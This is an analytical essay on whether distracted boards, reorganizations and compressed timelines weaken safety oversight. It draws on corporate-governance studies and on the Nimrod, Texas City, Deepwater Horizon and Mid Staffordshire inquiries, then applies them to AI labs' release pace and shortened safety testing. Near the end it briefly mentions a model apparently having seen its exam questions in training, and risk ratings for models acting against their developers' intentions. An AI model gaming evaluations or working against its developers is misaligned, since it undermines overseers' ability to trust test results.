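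A loss of 1.55% seems large for one part-time director's extra committee work. This explanation also requires investors to notice quickly that a death at one company will burden a director of another. The later decline in earnings quality is more relevant to AI labs because it reflects what companies did rather than what investors expected.

Another problem, raised by Ljungqvist and Raff (2017) in *Busy Directors*, is that a director's death shrinks the board as well as making the survivors busier. This probably matters less than it first appears, because the death shrinks company A's board, while Falato and colleagues measured the effects at other companies.

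Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, studied a wider range of distractions at the 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies in a standard share index from 2000 to 2013. They counted directors as distracted if they were seriously ill or injured, had won a major award, or had an important role at another company going through an event such as a takeover, a fraud investigation or a change of CEO. About 22% of independent directors met this definition in a typical year.

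Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings. They also traded less in the company's shares, a sign that they knew less about it, and were more likely to leave the board unexpectedly. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of distracted directors lowered return on assets by 2.9% and Tobin's Q, a measure of a company's market value relative to its assets, by nearly 4%.

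Masulis and Zhang found that accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and that acquisitions turned out worse mainly when the distracted directors had acquisition experience. If this carries over to AI labs, the distraction of the two or three directors who understand safety matters more for safety than the distraction of the board as a whole. At OpenAI, these directors would mostly be members of the Safety and Security Committee.

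This study's weakness is that many of the distractions were far from random. A takeover or a slump in profits at one of a director's companies may reflect conditions that also affect the other, or a poor director may be harming both. Masulis and Zhang found consistent results when they used only illnesses and awards, and when they excluded recessions, which makes these explanations less likely. Attendance changed only slightly. Most distracted directors presumably still came to meetings, perhaps without having read the papers, so attendance may be a poor measure of oversight.

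It is less clear what executives do when their directors are distracted. *Director attention and firm value* (Renjie and Verwijmeren, 2018) examines directors who also had seats in unrelated industries. When shocks hit those industries, the directors missed more meetings and firm value fell. Management tended to become less active, though one might expect it to take more risks. At a lab, a passive management might put off a risky release, but it might equally put off fixing a known weakness in a model that millions of people already use.

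Busy directors can also become better at their jobs. Ljungqvist and Raff studied 43 brokers that closed their research operations between 2000 and 2008, ending analysts' coverage of listed companies in more than 4,000 cases. With fewer outsiders watching, directors monitored the affected companies more and, on average, monitored their other companies less. But when the two companies were in related industries, directors monitored both more, apparently because what they learned at one was useful at the other.

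By analogy, the effect of a board dispute on a lab's oversight should depend on what the dispute is about. Directors who spend a month arguing about a share sale learn little that helps them judge a model. A month investigating whether the CEO misled them about safety tests may leave them tired but better at overseeing the lab.

Ljungqvist and Raff also examined how the busy director's colleagues responded. Usually they did less themselves, but in companies facing a crisis they did more to compensate. This is somewhat reassuring for a lab where one director is distracted during an emergency, but much less so when a fight involves the whole board, because nobody is free to compensate.

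### Mergers and changed employment models

The studies so far concern one person's lost time. Reorganizations can take up an entire management team's time, and they change who reports to whom.

The best-known study of this kind is *Process and impact of mergers of NHS trusts* (Fulop et al., *BMJ*, 2002), which examined mergers of the British health service organizations that run hospitals and other services in London. Senior managers lost their focus on services while they dealt with the merger, and planned improvements to services came late. Nobody had decided that the improvements no longer mattered, which makes this close to how a lab might experience crowding out. But the evidence comes largely from interviews at a small number of trusts, and people who have been through an unpopular merger may blame it for delays that would have happened anyway.

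Larger studies of hospital mergers have trouble finding a fair comparison. In Norway, more than 90% of public hospitals went through at least one merger between 2000 and 2010, according to *The effect of hospital mergers on long-term sickness absence among hospital employees*, which left few unmerged hospitals for comparison. Mergers can also bring money. *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* concerns a Brooklyn hospital that had poor mortality rates and lacked funds for technology before the medical system NYU Langone took it over in 2016. If its patients fared better afterwards, the benefits of the new money could have outweighed any harm from the disruption.

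The timing of the disruption can be unclear too. *Quality of care after a horizontal merger between two large academic hospitals* describes two Amsterdam teaching hospitals that merged their executive boards in June 2018 but planned to combine their departments gradually, in clusters. The busiest months for top managers and for nurses may have been years apart. Similarly, the date a lab announces a reorganization may be a poor guide to when its safety team's work was interrupted.

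Young technology companies are closer to AI labs in age and culture. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied high-technology start-ups whose leaders changed their "employment model", their basic idea of how the company should treat and manage its staff. For example, a successor might replace a founder's reliance on trust and shared enthusiasm with formal rules. Such changes led more employees to leave, especially the most senior ones, and these departures hurt the company's performance.

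Hannan, Baron and colleagues' *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006), a follow-up study of Silicon Valley companies, found that changing a company's employment model did more damage than replacing its founding CEO with an outsider. A new leader alone did not significantly raise a company's failure rate, though its share price grew more slowly for a while, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007).

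These studies suggest that a lab may suffer more from a change in how it treats its researchers than from a change of CEO. The harm comes from losing people who know how things work, including, in Ocasio's terms, which channels will get a warning to the top, and has little to do with how busy executives are. The main weakness of this evidence is that companies often change their employment model because something is already going wrong, and that earlier problem could cause both the departures and the poor performance.

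### Studies that measure harm to people

Very few statistical studies link pressure on management to safety itself. Two of the most relevant have little to do with managers losing time, but they help show what else can affect safety.

Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) that American companies whose profits met or just beat analysts' forecasts had higher workplace injury rates than other companies. This is probably because managers who were about to miss a target pushed their staff harder and cut spending on safety.

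This supports the priorities explanation. The managers were paying close attention to the forecast, so more time would have helped only if they had used it to find a safer way to hit the target. An AI lab that wants to release a model before a competitor does, or before a share offering, is in a similar position. Still, the study can't show what each manager was thinking, and companies that only just meet their targets may differ from others in ways that also affect injuries.

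Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no general decline in safety at American nuclear plants that were sold, compared with plants that were not. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, many regulated utilities sold their nuclear plants to companies that had to earn their profits in the market. The sales changed the plants' owners, senior managers and financial incentives, so the finding is a counterexample to the idea that upheaval at the top always harms safety.

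Two features of nuclear power may explain this. An unsafe reactor may have to shut down and earns nothing while it is closed, so the new owners' pursuit of profit gave them some reason to keep it safe. A federal regulator also had inspectors at the plants and the power to close them, and it stayed in place when the owners changed. AI labs have a weaker financial reason for safety, since a model with a hidden flaw can earn money for months. At the labs, the executives whose attention is in doubt make many of the decisions that inspectors would check at a reactor.

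Hausman's safety measures also leave out the worst case, a meltdown, because none of the plants had one. They cover more frequent events, such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation. The data can show that these smaller problems did not increase, but one can only infer that the risk of a meltdown did not rise either.

### How much data a lab study would need

The same problem is worse for AI. Suppose that one model release in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe when leaders are paying attention, and one in 500 when they are distracted. These numbers are invented, but a doubling of the risk would obviously matter. For a standard statistical test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of releases needed in each group is roughly

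7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities of catastrophe. This comes to about 23,500 attentive releases and as many distracted ones. If the frontier labs together released 50 models a year, half of them during turmoil, the study would take 940 years.

A study of a more common outcome would be feasible. Suppose safety staff are refused more testing time before 20% of ordinary releases and 40% of releases during turmoil. The same formula gives about 80 releases in each group, or a little over three years of data. In practice it would take longer, because ten releases during one lab's year-long dispute are closer to one observation than to ten.

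Studies of directors also take this approach. They measure accounting quality, a result of oversight that researchers can observe long before a company collapses. At a lab, the equivalent would be something like the number of known problems still open on release day. Labs would have to record these problems the same way in calm and turbulent months, and let outsiders see the records. Researchers would also have to assume that the lapses they can count have the same causes as the catastrophe they fear. That is reasonable if a tired committee misses problems of every size, but not if it checks every familiar danger and fails to imagine a new one.

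## What accident inquiries found about reorganizations and safety

Accident investigators read the minutes and emails from before a disaster and question the people who wrote them, so they can often find out what a distracted manager left undone, which profits and share prices can't show. Inquiries into two British and two American disasters examined organizations that had been reorganizing or trying to change their status beforehand.

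The investigators had different powers. In Britain, the chairman of an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel evidence, though most people provide it when asked informally, according to the *Inquiries Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005). Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers* reports that an inquiry with no statutory basis cannot order anyone to produce documents or appear. The Francis inquiry into Mid Staffordshire hospital had full powers under the Act. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), on BP's Texas City refinery, came from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that can issue subpoenas.

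The Nimrod Review, the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) all had to rely on cooperation. The BP panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, was a second group that looked at the company's refineries. BP formed and paid for the panel, as the Safety Board's head noted in the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt* on the panel's report.

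### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss for the defence secretary, said in his 2013 speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. Chapter 13 of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is titled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* and traces the neglect of one safety document back to a reorganization.

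The reorganization began with a defence review in 1998. In April 2000 the Ministry of Defence merged the support services of the army, navy and air force into a single Defence Logistics Organisation, with 43,000 staff and a target to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The target came on top of a 3% budget cut and assumed savings of another 3% a year. General Sir Sam Cowan, the organization's first chief, told Haddon-Cave that the 20% target was his own and could have been 15% or 25%.

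By mid-2002 the organization had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but achieved only 5.6 of the targeted 20 percentage points. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, took over that September, six months before British forces invaded Iraq, and sped up the programme. He admitted he had "no idea" at the time whether the target was achievable.

The neglected document was the Nimrod's safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe to fly. Producing it took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave found that it missed the key dangers and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

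Group Captain George Baber led the team responsible for the Nimrod safety case. He also had to find savings, negotiate a new kind of contract with industry, support the Nimrods' growing part in two wars, keep an old aircraft flying past its planned retirement and look after the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight. Baber was also the team's own project engineer, so he had to insist on safety while delivering on time and within budget. Haddon-Cave concluded that, because of these other duties, Baber gave the safety case less personal attention than it needed. Wing Commander Michael Eagles, the next most relevant officer, was absorbed in negotiating support contracts. That left the safety manager, Frank Walsh, to handle the work without enough supervision or insight.

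Haddon-Cave's findings are unusually direct evidence of crowding out because he identified the people, the task they neglected and the work they did instead. But he inferred the shortage of time from the number of duties they had and from interviews, rather than from records of their hours, and officers facing blame for 14 deaths had good reason to stress how busy they had been.

Meanwhile the ministry was removing people who might have caught the mistakes. In the 1990s the Chief Engineer of the RAF personally cross-examined the officers in charge of each type of aircraft, at meetings Cowan described as "grand theatre". The ministry abolished the post in 2000, and the meetings stopped. The senior officer who delegated airworthiness authority to Baber then oversaw about 25 teams like his. Baber's immediate superiors between 2002 and 2005 were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none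 of whom could easily challenge an engineer's judgement.

Haddon-Cave lists ten ways in which the ministry weakened its safety system and concedes that the effect of each is difficult to determine. At least one came too late to have caused the bad safety case. The ministry removed a senior tier from the chain of delegation, which left Baber feeling "abandoned", but it did so on 1 April 2005, when the safety case was already complete. A closer superior could at most have spotted the safety case's errors in the 17 months between then and the fire.

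Confidence in the aircraft, rather than busy officers, could also explain the careless safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that may write a careless safety case however much time they have. A less busy superior might not have noticed either, since auditors examined the team's safety management in February 2004 and September 2005 and were largely satisfied both times.

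### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack of 1950s design and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injuring 180. The Chemical Safety Board's investigators conducted 370 interviews and reviewed over 30,000 documents.

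BP had acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. It broke up Amoco's central group for process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks, and left most of this work to individual sites. In 2001 it combined the refinery with four chemical plants. From then until 2004, the process safety staff reported to a department serving the whole complex rather than to the head of the refinery. BP then dissolved the complex and moved the process safety staff to another department. The refinery had nine managers after 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Weeks before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen leadership change so often in so short a time.

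The reporting change closely resembles the lost channel in Ocasio's theory. But the Safety Board's evidence that the change weakened process safety is fairly thin, resting largely on the consultants' opinion and an expert's general article about mergers.

The evidence on cost-cutting is clearer. BP set out to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and again in 2005. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising abnormal start-ups. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the unit's vent system to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but BP chose a cheaper option.

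Managers at BP's Texas City refinery had been warned of a fatal accident, with "Texas City kills someone" named as a key risk for 2005. BP's group managers had received warnings about ageing equipment and budget cuts since 2002, although the regular safety reports to top executives and the board left out the refinery's three major accidents. Executives did pay attention to safety, but they were reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, such as falls, which is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

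The Baker Panel also described "initiative overload" at BP's five American refineries. Headquarters had sent them so many well-meant programmes that refinery staff could not cope, and the panel thought this "may have undermined" process safety. The panel did not show that executives were short of time. BP had also told it not to look for the root causes of the Texas City explosion, so while initiative overload is a plausible diagnosis of BP's refineries in general, it does not explain the deaths at Texas City in particular.

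The two investigations seem to disagree about cost-cutting because they addressed different questions. The panel considered whether BP had intentionally skimped on safety to save money. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of this, but the panel itself said only that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever done so. The Safety Board, which blamed "drastic cost-cutting", examined what the cuts did to the refinery. Those effects are easier to establish than what executives intended, and the Board's finding does not depend on anyone having chosen profit over lives.

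### Deepwater Horizon and Mid Staffordshire

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. BP had recently put its drilling engineers and operations staff under separate chains of command. The Chief Counsel's report (2011), written for the presidential commission on the spill, includes an email that John Guide, who supervised the rig's operations for BP from the shore, sent to a manager, David Sims, three days before the blowout. Guide complained about constant last-minute changes, asked what authority he had, and wrote that since the split "I do not know what I can and can't do".

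Sims replied that they should talk that afternoon. What Guide lacked was less a manager's time than a clear idea of who could decide.

The email is striking evidence of confusion, but it is only loosely connected to the blowout. On the last day, people on the rig misread a pressure test and wrongly concluded that the well was sealed. Clearer authority on shore might have prompted somebody to call an engineer about the odd readings, or it might have made no difference. The commission also found that many of the decisions that increased the risk had saved time and money. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said that investigators had seen no instance of anyone consciously putting dollars ahead of safety. These findings roughly match the Baker Panel's.

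Between about 2005 and 2009, staff at Stafford Hospital in England left some patients unwashed, in pain or without help to eat and drink. Meanwhile, the hospital's board was trying to save money and win foundation trust status, which gives a public hospital more independence from the government. It won that status in February 2008. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the public inquiry (2013), concluded that the board had sacrificed acceptable care to pursue this status, balanced accounts and national waiting-time targets.

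The hospital's directors cut staff to improve its finances, because their application for a new legal status depended on them. The application also took up the directors' time, but they might well have made the same cuts with twice as many hours and the same ambition, so crowding out alone probably doesn't explain the cuts. Reorganization itself did more damage outside the hospital. In 2006 the government merged the regional and local health bodies that were supposed to oversee the hospital, and knowledge of its problems was lost in the handover.

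### Time, responsibility and goals

The investigators often did not separate three problems: leaders who were short of time, people who did not know who was responsible, and goals that ranked cost or status above safety. The evidence is stronger for some of these problems than for others.

| Disaster | Leaders short of time | Unclear responsibility | Goals that put cost or status first |
|---|---|---|---|
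| Nimrod | Strong, for the officers running the team | Strong | Strong |
| Texas City | Weak for executives, moderate for refinery staff | Moderate | Strong |
| Deepwater Horizon | Weak | Strong, but with a loose link to the blowout | Moderate |
| Mid Staffordshire | Weak | Moderate, mainly among outside overseers | Strong |

Only the Nimrod inquiry gives strong evidence of a shortage of time, and even there the shortage is hard to separate from the officers' priorities. Haddon-Cave writes that savings became the main focus of the officers' "time and attention", which could mean that they had too few hours or that they had the wrong goals.

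Baber would probably have read the safety case more closely if a capable deputy had freed up his time by finding the savings. In December 2004 he successfully argued against abolishing the ministry's committee on the airworthiness of fixed-wing aircraft, writing that airworthiness should have "primacy in all that we do". Writing this doesn't prove that he acted on it, but it suggests he hadn't decided that safety was unimportant.

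More time would have changed the documents from Baber's superiors much less, because they reflected what the organization valued. The logistics organization's 2003 business plan listed 12 top risks, all to do with business and implementation, and lack of time doesn't explain why safety was missing. Baber's letter of delegated authority ran to 31 paragraphs and dealt with airworthiness in the last one. Promotion reflected the same priorities, as ambitious officers on two-year postings knew that delivering savings was the way to win it.

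In the Nimrod case, priorities best explain the failures near the top, and lack of time best explains those lower down. The priorities at the top also caused the lack of time below, because work on Cowan's target took up Baber's schedule. Something similar could happen at an AI lab even if the CEO had plenty of time, so giving the CEO a lighter schedule would not help. If the CEO insists on a launch date, the head of safety may spend the month before it in launch meetings and neglect the test results despite caring about them.

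Unclear responsibility is a separate problem because it can persist even when everyone has time and cares about safety. In December 2002 consultants told the ministry that responsibilities for managing safety were not clear through an aircraft's life. They recommended appointing a senior officer to champion safety, but the ministry did not take this up. By January 2005 its own aviation safety centre was describing the system as confusing and "seemingly dysfunctional". Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry had left risk "orphaned", with "everyone involved but no-one responsible".

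His remedies follow from this. In a later speech, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that many of his 84 recommendations were about clarifying responsibility and simplifying procedures. Neither requires more of leaders' time, and simpler procedures might save some.

### Reorganizations that harmed nobody

Inquiries start from a disaster and look for what came before it. They don't count the organizations that reorganized just as drastically and had no accident. Suppose that 80% of large organizations go through a major upheaval in any six-year period, an invented but not absurd figure. Even if upheavals were harmless, there would be a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power) that four disasters picked at random had all followed one. If the disasters were picked because an upheaval preceded them, the chance would be 100%. The American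 nuclear plants Hausman studied changed owners without any general decline in safety, and cases like that never get an inquiry.

Investigators also know that an accident followed, so a busy manager who skimmed a report beforehand looks negligent to them. Managers who skim similar reports and avoid an accident by luck go unnoticed.

Warnings from before the accident are less open to this objection. In July 1998, eight years before the fire, an RAF review team reported that the Nimrod force was doing as much as ever with fewer people and fewer working aircraft. It called for "highly attentive management" to keep the aircraft safe. Officials dismissed the concerns as uninformed crew-room talk. The team wrote without hindsight, but nobody has counted how many similar warnings were about aircraft that then flew safely until retirement.

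The Baker Panel came closest to a proper comparison because it examined all five of BP's American refineries, which received initiatives from the same headquarters but had different cultures. The panel found a very positive and trusting environment at Cherry Point, Washington, and a generally positive one at Carson, California. At Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, it found that BP had not established good communication between managers and workers.

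Changes of ownership do not explain the pattern. BP had acquired four of the five refineries, including Cherry Point, in its mergers of 1999 and 2000, but it already owned Toledo, one of the three with poor trust. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) refers to a later fatal fire at Toledo, though trust is not the same as safety. Five refineries are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that local managers can protect a site from a lot of upheaval above them, and that a site can have serious problems without a change of owner.

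The inquiries are good evidence that a reorganization can take attention away from safety, and the Nimrod inquiry shows in some detail how. They are poor evidence of how often this happens. Statistical studies of mergers are better evidence of frequency because they can include mergers that no accident followed, but they rarely show what happened inside the organizations.

### Assessing a reorganization before making it

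Chemical plants have long used a procedure called management of change, in which engineers check what could go wrong before they alter equipment. Reorganizations can be as dangerous as equipment changes, so regulators and industry bodies extended the procedure to changes in staffing and structure. In Britain, nuclear sites had to assess such changes from April 2000, after incidents at the Dounreay site in Scotland the year before. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published guidance for other major hazards in 2003. The Ministry of Defence adopted a similar rule only in 2006, the year the Nimrod caught fire.

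The Executive's guidance covers mergers, job cuts, the loss of key people, and the centralizing or decentralizing of functions, at head office as well as on site, as the Chemical Safety Board notes. It asks managers to work through three steps:

1. **Prepare.** They decide who is in charge of the change and involve the people whom it affects.
2. **Assess.** They look at the risks of the new structure and, separately, at the risks of the transition, when staff may be doing their old and new jobs at once. One way is to list every safety task, who does it now and who will do it afterwards. Another is to take a plausible accident and ask whether the new organization could handle it.
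3. **Carry out and monitor.** They avoid making too many changes at once, and they check afterwards whether the arrangements work.

The list of tasks mainly addresses unclear responsibility, but it should also show when a reorganization closes a channel of communication. At Texas City, it would have shown that the process safety staff were about to lose their direct line to the head of the refinery. The separate review of the transition addresses shortages of time. The method doesn't stop leaders from ranking cost above safety, but they would have to put that decision in writing.

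Cowan and Haddon-Cave disagreed about the hardest question, which is what to assess. Cowan made no overall assessment of the 20% target and argued that none was necessary, because staff would assess each measure for risk as it came up. But a measure that takes two hours of a team leader's week will pass on its own, and so will twenty more like it, though together they take 42 hours a week, more than a team leader with any other work can spare. Haddon-Cave was surely right that somebody should have considered the whole load at the start.

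Assessments also take up management time. If each of the 900 initiatives had needed four hours of a manager's attention, again an invented figure, they would have taken 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. One serious assessment of the whole programme would have taken less time and probably been more useful. The ministry's 2006 rule sensibly requires effort in proportion to the significance of the change, but it assigns the assessment to the people proposing the change, who have an incentive to find it safe.

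Managers may also fail to act on a review's findings. The Chemical Safety Board argued that the Texas City disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety implications of its changes. BP's policy already required such reviews for changes to staffing and organization, but managers mostly held informal discussions instead. They did carry out a review before giving control-room operators extra duties, and then did not properly implement its findings. Staff at the refinery also ticked off safety steps that nobody had completed, and could easily have treated a form about reorganizations the same way.

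In the United States, federal process safety rules required companies to assess changes to equipment, chemicals and procedures, but assessing changes to organization or staffing remained voluntary. A 2002 survey cited by the Safety Board found that 44% of chemical companies included organizational change in their assessment programmes.

No official inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony has yet published findings on an AI lab's safety decisions, so outsiders depend heavily on what the labs choose to release, such as OpenAI's 2026 incident report. Labs are also much smaller than the Ministry of Defence and reorganize faster, so the British cases are an imperfect guide to how long any disruption would last. Labs could still easily copy the list of tasks. Before a lab broke up a safety team, a manager could write down every test the team runs, every launch it can delay and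 every executive it can warn directly, along with the name of the person who would be responsible for each the day after. This might take an afternoon, and any item without a name would be safety work that was about to lose its owner.

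## How much time safety reviews get at AI labs

Nobody outside the frontier labs has seen a decision-maker's calendar, so outsiders rely on launch dates, published safety reports, a few leaked testing periods and accounts from people who have worked at the labs. This evidence shows fairly clearly that safety decisions have become more frequent and that staff often get less time to test a model. It shows much less about how many hours executives spend on those decisions.

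### Launches and safety reports

Anthropic had four Claude model launches in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025, counting models announced on the same day as one launch. In 2026 it had at least 13 by early December, or about one every three to four weeks. It released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, and Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Over the summer it released Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. From September it added Fable 5.1, three models in the 5.5 family and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

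OpenAI has sped up too. It launched two main models in 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and around nine general-purpose models in 2025. GPT-5 came almost 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra almost 13 months after GPT-5. Google DeepMind's launches are harder to count because it often releases a preview or "experimental" version first, but it launched two numbered generations a year, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 in 2025.

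The date of a safety report doesn't always show when the review took place. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Staff may have finished the tests before the release and written them up afterwards, or they may still have been testing after the release.

Many reports are also short updates. In November 2026, four of the eight recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page were addenda or updates to earlier reports, and the other four covered specialized products, such as an image generator and a voice model. Counting every document as a full review would exaggerate the workload.

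A lab can reasonably spend less time on a model that differs little from the last one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model's abilities did not go beyond those of the company's most capable model. If most launches are like these, 13 in a year may need little more deliberation than six.

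But a small upgrade can still cross an important risk threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an approach similar to that for earlier models in the series, yet GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose OpenAI model to need protections for High capability in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Risk can also build up gradually over several releases. Anthropic rated the risk of Sonnet 5 acting against its developers' intentions as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Several increases of this size could each pass without much discussion, just as each of the Ministry of Defence's cost-cutting measures could pass on its own.

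Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are a partial remedy, since they cover the company's models together. The system card for Fable 5.1 refers to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company had become less certain of its conclusions after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card also describes Fable 5.1 and its sibling Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models the company had released. Anthropic launched both models on 1 September, so its decision-makers had a broad reassessment of risk and a stronger model to consider at about the same time.

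### What the pace means for the people who sign

The average number of open reviews equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. If every review at Anthropic lasted six weeks, the four launches of 2023 would have produced an average of 0.46 open reviews, with none open for more than half of the year. At the 2026 rate, the average would be about 1.8.

A lab can handle frequent safety reviews by hiring more testers and running reviews in parallel, but it has only one CEO and one Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's policy, many releases between Risk Reports need only the officer's approval, which saves the CEO time but means the officer has to make decisions almost continuously.

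The reports are also long. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews them in detail, noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that this model came only six weeks after Opus 4.7 and had a 244-page system card. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages. In his review of it, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz passed over much of what had not changed and admitted that at some point a reader has to say "okay sure" and skip things, even though he reads these documents by choice and has no company to run.

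Even so, a CEO who wanted to read every card could find the time, but would have to give up something else. If all 13 cards were as long as the one for Opus 4.8, they would total about 3,200 pages. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 106 hours, or about two and a half hours a week from February to early December. This probably overstates the work, because cards for smaller models tend to be shorter, and an executive may get a good internal summary instead.

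The reading isn't spread evenly over the year, however. The 319-page card alone would take more than ten hours. If staff finish the crucial chapters in the last week before a launch, a CEO would have to clear a full working day for reading in a week that is probably busy. A shortage of time is much more plausible over that week than over the year.

### From months to days of testing

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. Later testing periods were often far shorter. In May 2024, OpenAI compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post that July. One of them complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

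The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had previously taken months. Some people testing its next model, o3, had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Labs do not routinely publish how many days they test each model, so figures for 2026 are incomplete. Anthropic gave an unusually precise timeline for Mythos Preview. It held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matched its developers' intentions) before making an early version widely available to employees on 24 February. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and at first gave access only to selected organizations.

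The 24 hours covered only the decision to use the model inside the company, and testing continued for weeks before outsiders got access. But internal use is also risky if a model can damage the company's own systems, and one day leaves little time for a senior person to hear about a surprising result and think it through.

OpenAI said the evidence that GPT-6 Astra had a Critical capability was preliminary, then released the model 16 days later. Testing had started earlier, but OpenAI may have had to make its final judgment on the model's safeguards within those 16 days.

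Outside investigators have also been short of time. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which study how AI systems might escape human control, examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident. The investigators called their inquiry "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Why fewer days may not mean less thought

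OpenAI's point about automation is serious. In a hypothetical 2023 review that took 60 days, testing might have taken 50 days and experts might have spent the other 10 interpreting and debating the results. If automation cuts testing to two days, the review takes 12 days and the experts still have 10. If the lab allows only five days for the whole review, the experts have three. An outsider who hears that testing fell from two months to "days" can't tell which of these happened.

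Automation also produces more results to interpret. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves showing how results change as the model spends more effort on a problem. It also used simulated deployment to forecast how often the model would produce forbidden content. Both methods should be more informative than a single score, but someone has to understand the curves and decide whether the forecast is believable.

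Some problems take a long time to find, however fast the tests run. The GPT-4 tester's discovery, for example, took two months. People need time to try odd ideas, notice that a result looks wrong and build a new test, as OpenAI's staff did when they suspected that Astra had seen its exam questions in training. Rerunning the previous month's automated tests would not have confirmed or ruled out that suspicion.

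The number of days between a model's first test and its release is a weak measure of management attention because it mostly reflects how long testers had. An executive could spend ten minutes on a six-month review or three days on a two-week one. It would be more useful to know when the executive received the findings, what questions they asked, and whether staff had time to answer them before the launch.

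### How the chief executives describe their time

The chief executives of the three labs have each spoken publicly about their schedules, but nobody has checked their accounts against their calendars.

In May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI announced that Fidji Simo would run the company's applications business, which he said would let him focus more on research, computing power and safety systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he probably spent a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on making sure the company's culture was good. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described a second working day, from around ten at night until about four in the morning, which he keeps for research and thinking.

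None of them said how much time they spend on release decisions. If Amodei works 60 hours a week, which is also a guess, his estimate implies that he spends 20 to 24 of them on culture. That could help safety a good deal if it makes employees more willing to report problems, but it isn't time spent on a particular model's test results. Hassabis's late nights suggest that he can protect long periods for concentrated work, but also that his ordinary working day doesn't have enough of them.

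Altman's statement is the most useful because it describes a change. A new deputy was going to free some of his hours while competition continued, which is close to a test of whether safety reviews are limited by a shortage of time or by low priority. Simo started in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 four weeks later, on 11 December. If the extra hours led to longer reviews, they did not slow the launches much.

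This is weak evidence for the priorities explanation. But Altman may have read the safety material more carefully without delaying anything, and both releases were fairly small updates. Pressure from competitors also grew that autumn, when Google launched Gemini 3, so his incentives changed.

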